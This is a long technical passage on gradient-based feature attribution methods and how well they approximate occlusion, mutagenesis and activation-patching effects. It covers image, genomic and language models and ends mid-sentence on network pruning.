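Gradient × Input also fails the third principle under the exponent rule. Its attributions for the polynomial add up to 20, twice the score. The assessment treats its shares as complete because it includes only the first-order term at the input, which Gradient × Input assigns entirely to that term's own feature.

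The third principle applies completeness to each term separately. This is reasonable for a method meant to divide a score among the features, but occlusion measures how much the score changes when a feature is removed. Removing $x_1$ from the polynomial lowers the score by 10. Someone who plans to delete that feature needs this number and would be misled by the 7 from Integrated Gradients. Deng and colleagues themselves write that a method that satisfies the principles is not necessarily ideal.

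They also compared the principles with infidelity, the average squared error from using the attributions to predict how perturbing the input changes the output. Methods that satisfied all three principles usually had lower infidelity on small networks with sigmoid units. These tests removed square patches of pixels, which put attributions that count interactions repeatedly at a disadvantage. Removing single pixels would favour occlusion, whose error would be zero by definition.

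### Redundant features

In the polynomial, the features need each other, and occlusion credits their joint contribution more than once. When each feature can replace the other, occlusion can miss their contribution entirely. Consider a score that stops rising once the sum of two features reaches 1:

$$S = \min(1, x_1 + x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

At $(1, 1)$ the sum is 2, so the score is 1 and both slopes are zero. Gradient × Input gives $(0, 0)$. Removing either feature alone leaves a sum of 1 and does not change the score, so occlusion also gives $(0, 0)$. Removing both lowers the score from 1 to 0.

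Along the line from zero to the input, the slope for each feature is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so Integrated Gradients gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. DeepLIFT gives the same result. The weighted sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio of output change to input change is one half.

The zeros follow from the formula for $J$. Each feature alone would raise the score by 1, so $\psi_1 = \psi_2 = 1$, and the interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. Occlusion adds the whole interaction to each feature's own effect, which gives $1 - 1 = 0$. The Shapley–Shubik method adds half of it, which gives 0.5.

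Gradient × Input is not inaccurate here as an estimate of occlusion. The slope is zero all the way from $x_1 = 1$ to $x_1 = 0$, so the remainder is zero too. Checking the gradient against single removals, however carefully, would confirm the gradient and still not reveal that the score depends on the two features together. The result changes at other inputs:

| Input | Score | Gradient × Input | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT |
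|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.4, 0.4)$ | 0.8 | 0.4 each | 0.4 each | 0.4 each |
| $(0.8, 0.8)$ | 1 | 0 each | 0.2 each | 0.5 each |
| $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 0 each | 0 each | 0.5 each |

Gradient × Input and occlusion agree in the first row because all the relevant inputs lie on the rising part of the function. They agree in the last row because either feature can fully substitute for the other. They differ only in between, where removing a feature crosses the kink. If a network can detect an object from either of two parts, both methods could therefore indicate that neither part matters.

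### When the Taylor series fails

One objection to the whole framework is that a Taylor series uses the derivatives at a single point, and in a ReLU network these carry no information about the function beyond the next kink. The function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ also illustrates this. At the input $(1, 1)$ the score is locally constant, so its Taylor series is just 1 and predicts that no removal has any effect. At the baseline the series is $x_1 + x_2$, which predicts a score of 2 at the input instead of 1. Neither series contains the interaction of −1, and further terms would not help because all the higher derivatives are zero at both points.

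In all three papers, Deng and colleagues answer in a footnote that networks with softplus can still give insight into ReLU networks. In their 2023 experiments, they tested only polynomials and networks with sigmoid units, because the abrupt gradient changes in ReLU networks could cause large measurement errors.

Softplus has derivatives of every order, but its Taylor series may not converge over the distance that an occlusion moves the input. If we replace the ReLU in the example with softplus of sharpness $\beta$, the series around the baseline converges only while $x_1 + x_2$ is less than $\sqrt{1 + (\pi/\beta)^2}$. For $\beta = 100$ this limit is about 1.0005, but $x_1 + x_2 = 2$ at the input. The series converges at the input only if $\beta$ is below about 1.8. Softplus is then at least 0.38 at the kink, where ReLU is 0, so it is a poor substitute for ReLU.

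Smooth activation functions have the same difficulty over long steps. The Taylor series of $\tanh$ around zero is $x - x^3/3 + 2x^5/15 - \dots$ and converges only for $|x|$ below $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$. At $x = 2$, the first one, two, three and four terms sum to 2, −0.67, 3.6 and −3.31, while the true value is 0.96.

The published tests do not show whether this matters in practice. In a 2023 experiment on a sigmoid network, the second-order formulas came within 2.7% of the actual attributions for every method tested. But the baseline was the input plus random noise, so the result supports the formulas for steps around the input rather than for complete removal. The zero error for Gradient × Input is not evidence, because its formula is Gradient × Input itself.

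The 2020 experiments were less favourable. On average, the second-order expansion missed the change in score by 8.4% in a fully connected network and by 42% in a convolutional one. For Integrated Gradients in the convolutional network, the squared discrepancy was 40%, which corresponds to a typical discrepancy of about 63%. The discrepancy tended to be larger for images on which the expansion was less accurate (correlation 0.72), which suggests that the missing higher-order terms caused much of it.

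Adding the second-order terms did improve the explanations. In a convolutional network with sigmoid units, average infidelity fell from 0.48 for the first-order explanation to 0.27. With softplus units, it fell only from 0.84 to 0.75. Softplus more closely resembles ReLU, so the smaller gain is consistent with the objection, but two networks are too few to establish the cause.

The alternating sums of network outputs define $\psi_i$ and $J_G$ without a Taylor series, so the definitions hold for any function, with or without kinks. Occlusion always equals $\psi_i$ plus every $J_G$ that involves feature $i$, and the Shapley–Shubik method always divides each $J_G$ equally, as the calculation for $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ showed. Only the rules for Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients depend on the series, because they refer to exponents. For a ReLU network, the shares for these two methods have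 to come from the slopes along the path.

### Curvature from the softmax

The logits of a ReLU network are linear between kinks, but the softmax that follows them is curved everywhere. In *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) derived the resulting Hessian exactly for the cross-entropy loss, $\ell = -\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class.

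Let $w_k$ be the gradient of the logit of class $k$ with respect to the input, and let $p_k$ be the probability of that class. The gradient and the Hessian of the loss are

$$\nabla \ell = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_y, \qquad H = W\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top\right) W^\top$$

where the columns of $W$ are the vectors $w_k$, and $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If we change the input by a step $\Delta$, each logit changes by $w_k \cdot \Delta$. The curvature along the step, $\Delta^\top H \Delta$, is the variance of these changes when we weight each class by its probability. The loss is therefore most curved where several classes are plausible and the step affects their logits differently.

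Singla and colleagues asked whether this curvature would alter a heatmap. Their method finds the change to the input that raises the loss most, with a penalty on large changes. With a first-order approximation of the loss, the best change is proportional to the gradient. Adding the Hessian gives a second-order version. They proved that the two changes point in almost the same direction when the predicted class has a probability near 1 and there are many classes. In this limit the loss curves only along the gradient, so including the curvature lengthens the change but doesn't alter its direction.

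They then computed both versions for 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, which distinguishes 1,000 classes. The two heatmaps were nearly the same for confident predictions but differed considerably for uncertain ones. A network with some sigmoid units showed a similar trend. Singla and colleagues conjectured that the second-order heatmaps are more faithful to the model when confidence is low, but they did not test this. They also left open the theory for low confidence and for few classes.

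This early result concerns the pattern of a heatmap. It does not show that the gradient predicts the size of a removal effect, because Singla and colleagues rescaled the heatmaps to the same overall magnitude before comparing them. Rescaling preserves the pattern but removes errors in overall magnitude, which matter when a gradient is used to approximate the effect of an occlusion.

Two-class classification shows how large that error can be. Suppose that removing a feature lowers the lead of the correct class by $d$ logits. The first-order estimate of the rise in the loss is $(1 - p)\,d$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, and the second-order term is $\tfrac{1}{2} p (1 - p)\,d^2$. The ratio of the second to the first is $\tfrac{1}{2} p d$, which does not shrink as confidence rises, even though both terms do.

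In the earlier example with a lead of 5 logits, the first-order estimate was 0.033 and the true effect was 0.686. The second-order term is two and a half times as large as the first-order estimate, but adding it raises the estimate only to 0.117. With only two classes, the gradient and the curvature always have the same direction, so normalised heatmaps would show no difference. The ratio of the second-order term to the first-order estimate is the same with a thousand classes if the removal lowers the lead over every other class equally.

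### Logit or probability

Explaining a logit instead of a probability avoids both the curvature of the softmax and the interactions it creates. Suppose a two-class network is linear up to the softmax, and two features each contribute 2.5 to a lead of 5 logits.

| Score to explain | Gradient × Input, each feature | Occlusion, each feature | Integrated Gradients, each feature | Effect of removing both |
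|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in logits | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Probability | 0.017 | 0.069 | 0.247 | 0.493 |
| Log probability | 0.017 | 0.072 | 0.343 | 0.686 |

When the output is the lead in logits, all the methods agree and their attributions sum to the joint effect. When the output is the probability, the two features become partly redundant, because either one alone gives a probability of 0.924. Occlusion accounts for only 0.138 of the joint effect of 0.493, and Gradient × Input for 0.033. The features contribute to the logits independently, so this redundancy comes entirely from the softmax. Deng and colleagues mention the probability of the target class as a possible output to explain, but in a confident classifier this choice can introduce large interactions.

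The probability is still the right score for someone who wants to know whether removing a feature would make the prediction uncertain. In the example, the occlusion values are small because the network would remain confident if either feature were removed. One cannot tell this from the logit attributions of 2.5 without also knowing the size of the lead.

Another drawback of explaining a single logit is that it ignores the other logits, while the softmax probabilities depend on the differences between them. If fur in a photograph adds 3 to the logits for both "dog" and "cat", an explanation of the "dog" logit gives the fur an attribution of 3, although the fur does not help to distinguish a dog from a cat. A feature that only lowers the "cat" logit would get an attribution of zero, although it makes "dog" more probable.

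Explaining the difference between two logits solves both problems: the fur receives zero, and the feature that counts against "cat" receives a positive attribution. But the difference only covers the chosen pair, so a feature that separates dogs from wolves would not appear in it. The gradient of the log probability compares the correct class with all the others at once, since it equals the slope of the correct logit minus the probability-weighted average slope of all the logits. This gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, which is why the table shows 0.017 instead of 2.5.

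Switching to logits does not remove curvature or interactions that arise earlier in the network. If $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ were a logit, Gradient × Input and occlusion would still assign zero to both features at $(1, 1)$.

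## How large is the gap in image, text and genomic models?

In a shallow classifier of film reviews, gradient attributions matched the effects of removing words almost exactly. In Inception V3, a large image classifier, the attributions often had the wrong sign. In a network that takes DNA sequences as input, where the perturbation is a mutation, gradient estimates had an average correlation of about 0.7 with the true effects.

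Most researchers measure the gap with a correlation, which ignores any error that multiplies all the attributions by the same factor or adds the same constant to them. If the score is a sum of squares, for example, Gradient × Input is always twice the occlusion, but their correlation is 1. A high correlation shows that the gradient gets the relative sizes of the effects right, but the absolute sizes can still be wrong.

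### Removing random sets of pixels and words

The earliest of these measurements come from experiments Ancona and colleagues published in 2017. They distrusted judging heatmaps by eye, because people tend to favour the explanation they expect, even if the network works differently. In one of their examples, which used a network with sigmoid units, Integrated Gradients gave high attributions to the empty space inside a handwritten zero, while occlusion did not. An empty centre is good evidence for a zero, so a person might well prefer the Integrated Gradients heatmap.

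To test this preference, Ancona and colleagues removed pixels one at a time, in the order each method ranked them, and recorded the output for the correct class. The output changed faster at first with the occlusion ranking, but after about 20 removals the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. They suggest that the pixels in the centre can substitute for one another, so removing one makes little difference but removing several lowers the score. Occlusion misses such redundancy, as it did for $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$.

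Which method looks better depends on how many pixels are removed, so they repeated the comparison for sets of many sizes. They measured how closely each method meets Sensitivity-n, which requires the attributions of $n$ features to add up to their joint effect. For each input and each $n$, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features, removed each set in turn, and computed the correlation between the fall in the output and the sum of the attributions. They varied $n$ from one feature to about 80% of all features and averaged the results over a thousand inputs from each dataset.

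The tests covered four datasets:

| Data | Networks |
|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | A fully connected and a convolutional network, with four activation functions |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | A simple convolutional network |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | Inception V3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | A shallow fully connected network and an LSTM |

On the film reviews, all the methods gave the same results for the shallow network, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every $n$. Ancona and colleagues conclude that the network was nearly linear, with each word adding to the output regardless of its context. The agreement was specific to this network, since DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients disagreed when applied to an LSTM on the same reviews.

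Occlusion has a correlation of 1 for single features by definition. In every experiment the correlation fell steadily as the sets grew, although it stayed fairly high for medium-sized sets in the simple networks. Double-counted interactions can explain the decline, because a set of $n$ features contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the number of possible errors grows much faster than the set. For large sets, Ancona and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP instead.

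The gradient methods did worst on Inception V3, where they often failed to predict whether a pixel raised or lowered the score. Their heatmaps for this network looked noisy, with abrupt changes from one pixel to the next. A slope can have the wrong sign if the function rises and then falls. In the earlier example, $S = 2x^2 - x^3$ at $x = 1.5$, removing $x$ lowers the score by 1.125, but the slope is already negative, so Gradient × Input is −1.125 and wrongly counts the feature as evidence against the class.

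The signs matter because inputs contain evidence against the correct class. In the digit example, removing some pixels raised the output. The signed attributions also had a correlation close to 1 for at least some set sizes, which would be unlikely if the negative values were meaningless.

Setting a random 80% of the pixels to zero produces an image unlike any photograph, so for large $n$ the test partly measures how the network responds to unfamiliar inputs. The networks are also old, and none is a transformer, the design that most current language models and many image models use. The results for Inception V3 and the LSTM may therefore not hold for current models. The result for the shallow network is less dated, because any network that behaves linearly will produce the same agreement.

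### Data with known effects

A network's true dependence on its inputs is usually unknown, but researchers can generate data from a formula and train a network to learn it. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, used formulas of the type

$$Y = \beta_0 + g(X_1)\,\beta_1 + \dots + g(X_{12})\,\beta_{12} + \text{noise}$$

where $g$ is linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous. They trained 200 sets of networks for each setting. For each feature, they then computed the correlation between its attributions and its true effects $g(x_j)\beta_j$ over 1,000 test cases.

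The formula contains no interactions, so occlusion and Integrated Gradients should nearly agree on a network that has learned it well. With a zero baseline, both differ from the true effect only by the constant $g(0)\beta_j$, which does not affect the correlation. The simulation therefore isolates the error that curvature and kinks cause in Gradient × Input.

Gradient × Input was nearly as accurate as the other methods for linear effects. For nonlinear effects, its correlation with the true effects was lower and varied more from one trained network to another. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT followed the true effects closely in both cases if the baseline was suitable. When Koenen and Wright gave some features ten times the weight of others, Gradient × Input still reached only moderate correlations for nonlinear effects and did especially poorly on the strong ones.

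A discontinuous effect is an extreme case of the flattened function described earlier. A trained network replaces the jump with a steep segment, so Gradient × Input is close to zero for most inputs and very large for the few that fall on the segment.

Most of the methods agreed when each feature was standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without standardisation, the methods that use a zero baseline became less accurate, especially for nonlinear effects, because zero can lie far from a feature's typical values, which lengthens the step from baseline to input. Using each feature's mean as the baseline fixed this for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Gradient × Input has no baseline to adjust, so the data have to be centred instead.

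The raw gradient failed this test, as expected, because a linear effect has the same slope for every test case, whatever the size of the effect. But it was very good at the simpler task of identifying which features had any effect. In another simulation, only 10 of 20 features did, and ranking the features by the size of the gradient separated the two groups almost perfectly when the effects were linear. A feature that doesn't affect the network's output has a slope of zero everywhere, so a large value can't make it appear important.

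Koenen and Wright tested only fully connected networks on artificial data without correlated features or interactions. Their results show the effect of curvature alone on gradient attributions. In real classifiers, interactions between features also affect these attributions.

### What a disagreement between methods means

The attribution methods often rank the features of the same input differently, which Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna's group compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Rank correlation compares only the order of the features. It is 1 if two explanations have the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

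Koenen and Wright repeated the comparison on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and also found that the rankings disagreed. They then took one feature at a time and correlated its attributions between methods across all the people in the data. By this measure, the methods largely agreed, except for those that use the raw gradient.

A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the model is $x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ averages 0 and $x_2$ averages 2, and a person has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$.

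| Baseline | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | More important feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 2 | $x_2$ |
| Average values | 1 | 0 | $x_1$ |

The two baselines reverse the ranking. But the attributions of $x_2$ under the two baselines differ by 2 for every person, so their correlation across people is 1. Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement between methods. Their simulations support this only for data without interactions.

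Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to five choices that define a method:

- how it represents an absent feature
- which reference input it uses
- which path it follows between the reference and the actual input
- which perturbations it treats as close to the input
- which quantity it passes backwards through the network

They argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the methods rest on different assumptions. A low rank correlation is therefore weak evidence against either method unless both explain the same output relative to the same baseline.

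Even then, the meaning of the disagreement depends on the methods' paths. Differences between Integrated Gradients and occlusion reveal interactions, while the difference between Gradient × Input and occlusion is the remainder of the Taylor approximation. The median that Sarpong and Commey cite pools comparisons among six methods, so it does not measure this remainder.

### Mutations as perturbations

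Genomic models avoid much of the uncertainty about baselines. Each position in a DNA sequence holds one of four letters: A, C, G or T. Replacing one letter with another gives a sequence that could exist, so there is no need to represent a missing letter. Biologists make the same change when they mutate a stretch of DNA letter by letter and measure the effect.

In silico mutagenesis, the computational version, replaces each letter with each of the three alternatives, one at a time, and records how the model's prediction changes. A sequence of $L$ letters needs $3L$ runs besides the original, which is 753 for 251 letters and 60,000 for 20,000 letters.

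Models usually receive each position as four numbers, one for each letter. The number for the letter that is present is 1 and the other three are 0. Changing the letter at position $l$ from $a$ to $b$ therefore changes two inputs: $s_{l,a}$ falls from 1 to 0, and $s_{l,b}$ rises from 0 to 1. Multiplying each change by its slope and adding the results gives the first-order estimate

$$f(s') - f(s) \approx \frac{\partial f(s)}{\partial s_{l,b}} - \frac{\partial f(s)}{\partial s_{l,a}}$$

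where $f$ is the model's prediction, $s$ the original sequence and $s'$ the mutated one. One gradient computation provides the slopes for all positions and letters, and so the estimates for all $3L$ mutations. Mutagenesis subtracts the original prediction from the new one, so a harmful mutation has a negative value, whereas occlusion uses the opposite sign.

If the model is smooth, the group formula for Taylor's theorem gives the error. The true effect exceeds the estimate by

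$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial s_{l,a}^2} + \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial s_{l,b}^2} - 2\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial s_{l,a}\,\partial s_{l,b}}\right)$$

evaluated somewhere between the two sequences. As with the occlusion of a single feature, no cross-derivatives with other positions appear, so the model may depend on combinations of distant letters without causing any error in the estimate for a single mutation.

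Gradient × Input instead keeps only the slope for the letter that is present. This estimates the effect of replacing that letter with four zeros, although the resulting input does not correspond to any sequence. Suppose the letter is A and the slopes at that position are as follows.

| | A (present) | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
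| Estimated effect of mutating A to this letter | 0 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

Gradient × Input assigns the A a score of 0.9, although replacing it with C should lower the prediction by only 0.1. The slopes may also contain a component that is meaningless for real sequences. If the model added the sum of the four numbers at this position to its prediction, the prediction for every valid sequence would rise by exactly 1. All four slopes would also rise by 1, and Gradient × Input would rise from 0.9 to 1.9. The estimated effects of the mutations would not change, because the extra 1 cancels when one slope is subtracted from another.

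In *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024) get one attribution per position by subtracting the average slope of the four letters from the slope of the letter present in the sequence. In the example this gives $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$. Majdandzic and colleagues had already proposed this correction for geometric reasons. Sasse and colleagues showed that it approximates the map biologists obtain from mutagenesis.

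### How well the gradient predicts mutations

Sasse and colleagues tested the estimate on a network that takes 251 letters of DNA and predicts how accessible that stretch is to proteins in each of 81 cell types. They computed the effects of all single mutations for 9,158 sequences from a chromosome held out of training. Across the 741,798 pairs of sequence and cell type, the correlation between estimated and true effects had a mean of 0.70 and a median of 0.73, and it was at least 0.6 in 87% of pairs. The uncorrected gradient did consistently worse.

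A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variance in the mutation effects unexplained. The estimates and the true effects mostly highlighted the same motifs, the short DNA patterns that proteins bind. But some motifs appeared only in the gradient's map, and a biologist who relied on that map could look for a binding site that the model does not use. Agreement tended to be lower for sequences with low predicted accessibility, but only weakly (correlation 0.29).

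Gradient estimates were much faster than mutagenesis. For 1,000 sequences of 1,000 letters, mutagenesis took 2,383 seconds and the gradient estimates took 11. At 20,000 letters per sequence, the estimates were 8,000 times as fast. The advantage is smaller when many outputs need explaining, such as predictions for different cell types, because each output needs its own backward pass, whereas one run on a mutated sequence gives all the predictions.

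To judge whether a correlation of 0.7 is good enough, Sasse and colleagues trained the same network from four random sets of initial weights. The mutation effects in two of these networks correlated at only 0.58 on average, so the gradient estimate matched its own network's mutation effects better than another network's effects did. They conclude that the approximation's error is within the uncertainty of the models.

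This is a good argument for someone who uses the network to learn about biology, since a result that changes with the random starting point is unreliable anyway. It is weaker for someone who wants to know how one particular network works. The mutation effects are exact for that network, and the gradient's error is no smaller because other networks behave differently. Averaging over several trained networks could reduce the random variation, but it would not remove an error they all share.

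The agreement changed during training in a way that suggests a cause:

| Stage of training | Accuracy on unseen sequences | Correlation of estimates with mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 7 passes through the data | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| 11 passes | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 400 passes | 0.34 | 0.71 |

Prediction accuracy here is the correlation between predicted and measured accessibility across cell types. Sasse and colleagues suggest that the network first learns linear relationships, which a gradient captures well, and then nonlinear ones, which improve its predictions but make the gradient less accurate. This fits the finding that the gradient estimates were most accurate for a network trained on 5% of the sequences, which predicted accessibility less well and missed some of the motifs. Their explanation does not cover the start of training, when the predictions were still random but the estimates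 were already about as accurate as in the finished network.

Changes to the design of the network had effects of similar size.

| Change to the original network | Correlation | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | – |
| ReLU throughout | 0.61 | No worse |
| Max pooling | 0.66 | No worse |
| No batch normalisation | 0.68 | No worse |
| No random shifting of sequences in training | 0.74 | Worse |
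| Squared-error loss | 0.76 | Worse |
| AdamW, an optimiser that keeps weights small | 0.82 | Worse |

ReLU gave the lowest correlation, and max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several values, also lowered it. Both create kinks, and a single mutation can cross one because it changes two inputs by their full range, from 0 to 1. In all three cases where the gradient estimates improved, the predictions got worse, so the accuracy of a gradient is a poor reason to prefer one network over another.

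### A better model with less accurate gradients

The conflict between accurate predictions and accurate gradients was sharper in a study of RNA. Valencia and Hendrix (2023), in *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, trained networks to distinguish messenger RNA, which cells translate into proteins, from long noncoding RNA, which they generally do not. They trained some networks only to predict the class, and others to also output the protein that the RNA encodes, with most of the training weight on the class and the beginning of the protein.

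They built each version with two architectures, a convolutional network and LFNet, which uses a Fourier transform to detect periodic patterns. Periodicity is useful because cells read RNA in groups of three letters, called codons. They computed attributions for the difference between the two classes' logits.

| | Class only | Class and protein |
|---|---|---|
| Classification score (F1), LFNet | 0.911 | 0.961 |
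| Classification score (F1), convolutional | 0.919 | 0.958 |
| Agreement of mutation effects between retrained networks, LFNet | 0.526 | 0.857 |
| Agreement of mutation effects between retrained networks, convolutional | 0.311 | 0.901 |
| Gradient against mutagenesis, averaged profiles, messenger RNA | 0.997 | 0.830 |
| Gradient against mutagenesis, averaged profiles, noncoding RNA | 0.996 | 0.969 |

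Learning to translate improved the classification and made the mutation effects far more reproducible, but it made the gradients less accurate. The last two rows, from LFNet, understate the problem because they compare profiles averaged over many transcripts, and averaging can cancel errors for individual mutations. For individual transcripts, Valencia and Hendrix describe the correlations as relatively poor for the networks that learned to translate and acceptable for those that learned only to classify. The best gradient method on the translating networks did substantially worse than the worst method on the classification-only networks.

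Sasse and colleagues' argument from retraining does not apply to the translating networks. Mutation effects in these networks hardly depend on the random starting point, so their disagreement with the gradient cannot be dismissed as ordinary variation between models. In the networks trained only on the class, the gradients approximate the mutation effects accurately, but retraining would change those effects.

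Valencia and Hendrix suggest that more complex models may be harder to approximate with gradients. The translating networks had learned to respond to start and stop codons, which mark where a protein begins and ends. A mutation that created an early stop codon sharply lowered these networks' score for messenger RNA, but such mutations barely changed the score from the networks trained only to classify.

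A single ReLU shows how a gradient can miss a new stop codon. Let a unit detect the stop codon UAA (RNA has U in place of T) by computing

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s_{1,U} + s_{2,A} + s_{3,A} - 2.5)$$

For the letters UCA, two of the three conditions hold, so the weighted sum is −0.5 and the unit is off. All its slopes are zero, so the gradient predicts that changing C to A has no effect, but the mutation completes the codon and raises the output to 0.5. For the opposite mutation, from UAA to UCA, the gradient predicts a fall of 1, but the output falls by only 0.5. Dependence on three letters does not cause the error, because the gradient would predict both mutations exactly if the unit multiplied the three inputs. This example shows one possible mechanism, but the study did not trace the errors to individual units.

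### Mutation-Directed Integrated Gradients

To improve the estimates, Valencia and Hendrix developed Mutation-Directed Integrated Gradients, which averages slopes along part of the path towards a mutated sequence. Ordinary Integrated Gradients is poorly suited to estimating the effects of single mutations. With a common baseline, which gives all four letters a value of 0.25 at every position, completeness guarantees only the total effect of changing the whole sequence.

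The new method uses a separate destination for each letter $b$: a sequence of the same length that consists only of $b$, written $\mathrm{poly}(b)$. The path starts at the actual sequence $x$ and stops at

$$X(b, \beta) = \beta \cdot \mathrm{poly}(b) + (1 - \beta) \cdot x$$

where $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the distance covered. At a position that now has the letter $a$, the input for $b$ rises by $\beta$ and the input for $a$ falls by $\beta$. Adding the two attributions gives

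$$\beta \times (\text{average slope for } b - \text{average slope for } a)$$

with both averages taken along the path. This is the first-order estimate with average slopes in place of the slopes at the input, multiplied by $\beta$. On a linear model where a mutation changes the score by −0.5, the method with $\beta = 0.25$ gives −0.125. The factor does not affect correlations, but anyone who needs the size of an effect has to divide by $\beta$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the result after this division approaches the first-order estimate.

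The choice of $\beta$ is a compromise. A real mutation changes its own two inputs completely, which favours a long path. But the path, unlike the mutation, also changes every other position towards $b$, so a long path brings in unrelated interactions. Theory does not determine the best value, so Valencia and Hendrix compared settings on 412 transcripts for which they had also run mutagenesis. The best $\beta$ was 0.25 for the translating networks and 0.1 for the others. The tuned method beat the first-order estimate, but a large gap remained for the translating networks.

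They then used it to look for recurring motifs in about 52,000 transcripts, with eight points on each path. This took slightly more than a day on one graphics processor, and they estimated that mutagenesis would have taken 7 to 22 times as long. The method only has to be right on average for such a search, and its averages followed those of mutagenesis fairly well. They recommend checking gradients against mutagenesis before using them to estimate the effect of a particular mutation in a particular transcript.

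### Several mutations at once

A personal genome differs from the reference sequence at many positions, so a model's prediction for it reflects the joint effect of many mutations. The effects of single mutations, even when computed exactly, need not add up to this joint effect. In *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data*, Rastogi, Reddy and colleagues (2026) examined how closely they do in Enformer, a network that predicts gene activity from DNA.

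They trained Enformer further on the genomes and gene activity measurements of several hundred people, using about 49,000 DNA letters around each gene. For genes included in this training, its predictions for new people had an average correlation of 0.28 with measured activity, up from 0.06 before it. They then replaced the network with a weighted sum of the mutations each person carries, weighting each mutation by its in silico mutagenesis score. The sum predicted gene activity about as well as the network did.

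Rastogi and colleagues conclude that the network treats these mutations as largely additive. Their test uses exact mutation effects, so it does not show that gradients would estimate those effects well. It also compares how accurately the network and the sum of these effects predict measured activity. With correlations near 0.28, the two could be equally accurate and still make different predictions for many people.

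The result applies to mutations typically about 1,000 letters apart, as in personal genomes. The network may still have learned strong interactions within a single binding site, where neighbouring letters act together.

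## How well do gradients predict the effect of patching a component of a language model?

Gradients identify most of the important neurons and attention heads in a language model, but they are much less reliable for larger components. For the outputs of whole layers of neurons, the correlation between gradient estimates and the measured effects of patching was 0.91 in one model and 0.006 in another. Several methods improve the estimates by changing how the backward pass handles the nonlinear parts of the network.

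The language models here are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep a vector of numbers for each token. This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to it. A layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of neurons that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the vector at the last position gives a logit for every possible next token.

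### Patching one component

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use the prompt "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to". A good model continues with "Jessica", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect-object identification. Their second prompt has "Ashley" in place of the second "Michael", so "Jessica" is no longer the only sensible answer.

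Activation patching uses such a pair to find the components that produce the answer. Researchers first run both prompts and store the activations, which are the network's intermediate results. They then run the first prompt again, replace one component's activation with its value from the second prompt, and let the later layers recompute. The change in the score is that component's perturbation effect. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, note that the technique is also called "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" and that there is little consensus on how to run it.

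Let $a$ be the component's activation on the first prompt, $a'$ its activation on the second, and $S(a)$ the score as a function of this activation alone. Activation patching measures the left side of

$$S(a') - S(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a S(a)$$

and attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, computes the right side. The dot stands for multiplying each number in the activation's change by its slope and adding the results. Suppose that the score is the lead of "Jessica" over "Michael" in logits, and that patching one head lowers it from 3 to 1.8. If the head's output consists of two numbers that change by −0.4 and −0.2, with slopes of 2 and 1, attribution patching gives $-0.8 - 0.2 = -1$ instead of the true −1.2. The sign is the reverse of occlusion's, so a negative value means that the original activation supported the answer.

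The baseline is now an activation that the model does produce, rather than a zero that it might never produce. The comparison excludes whatever the two prompts have in common. Each activation depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so activations before the changed name are the same in both runs, and both methods give them an effect of exactly zero. The results therefore show which components respond to the giver's name, but not how the model predicts that a name should come next.

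One can also patch in the other direction, running the second prompt with one activation from the first. This tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while the original direction tests whether it is necessary. The two results can differ for the same reason that insertion and occlusion gave different results for input features.

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every component. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to cover all components. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy extended it to the connections between components, which outnumber the components, with the same number of passes.

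### A precedent in pruning

Engineers have used the same kind of estimate since about 1990 to prune networks, that is, to delete the parts that matter least. Persand, Anderson and Gregg (2019), in *A Taxonomy of Channel Pruning Signals in CNNs*, list the variants. Deleting a weight $w$ means setting it to zero, so the second-order Taylor estimate of the rise in the network's loss $\ell$ is

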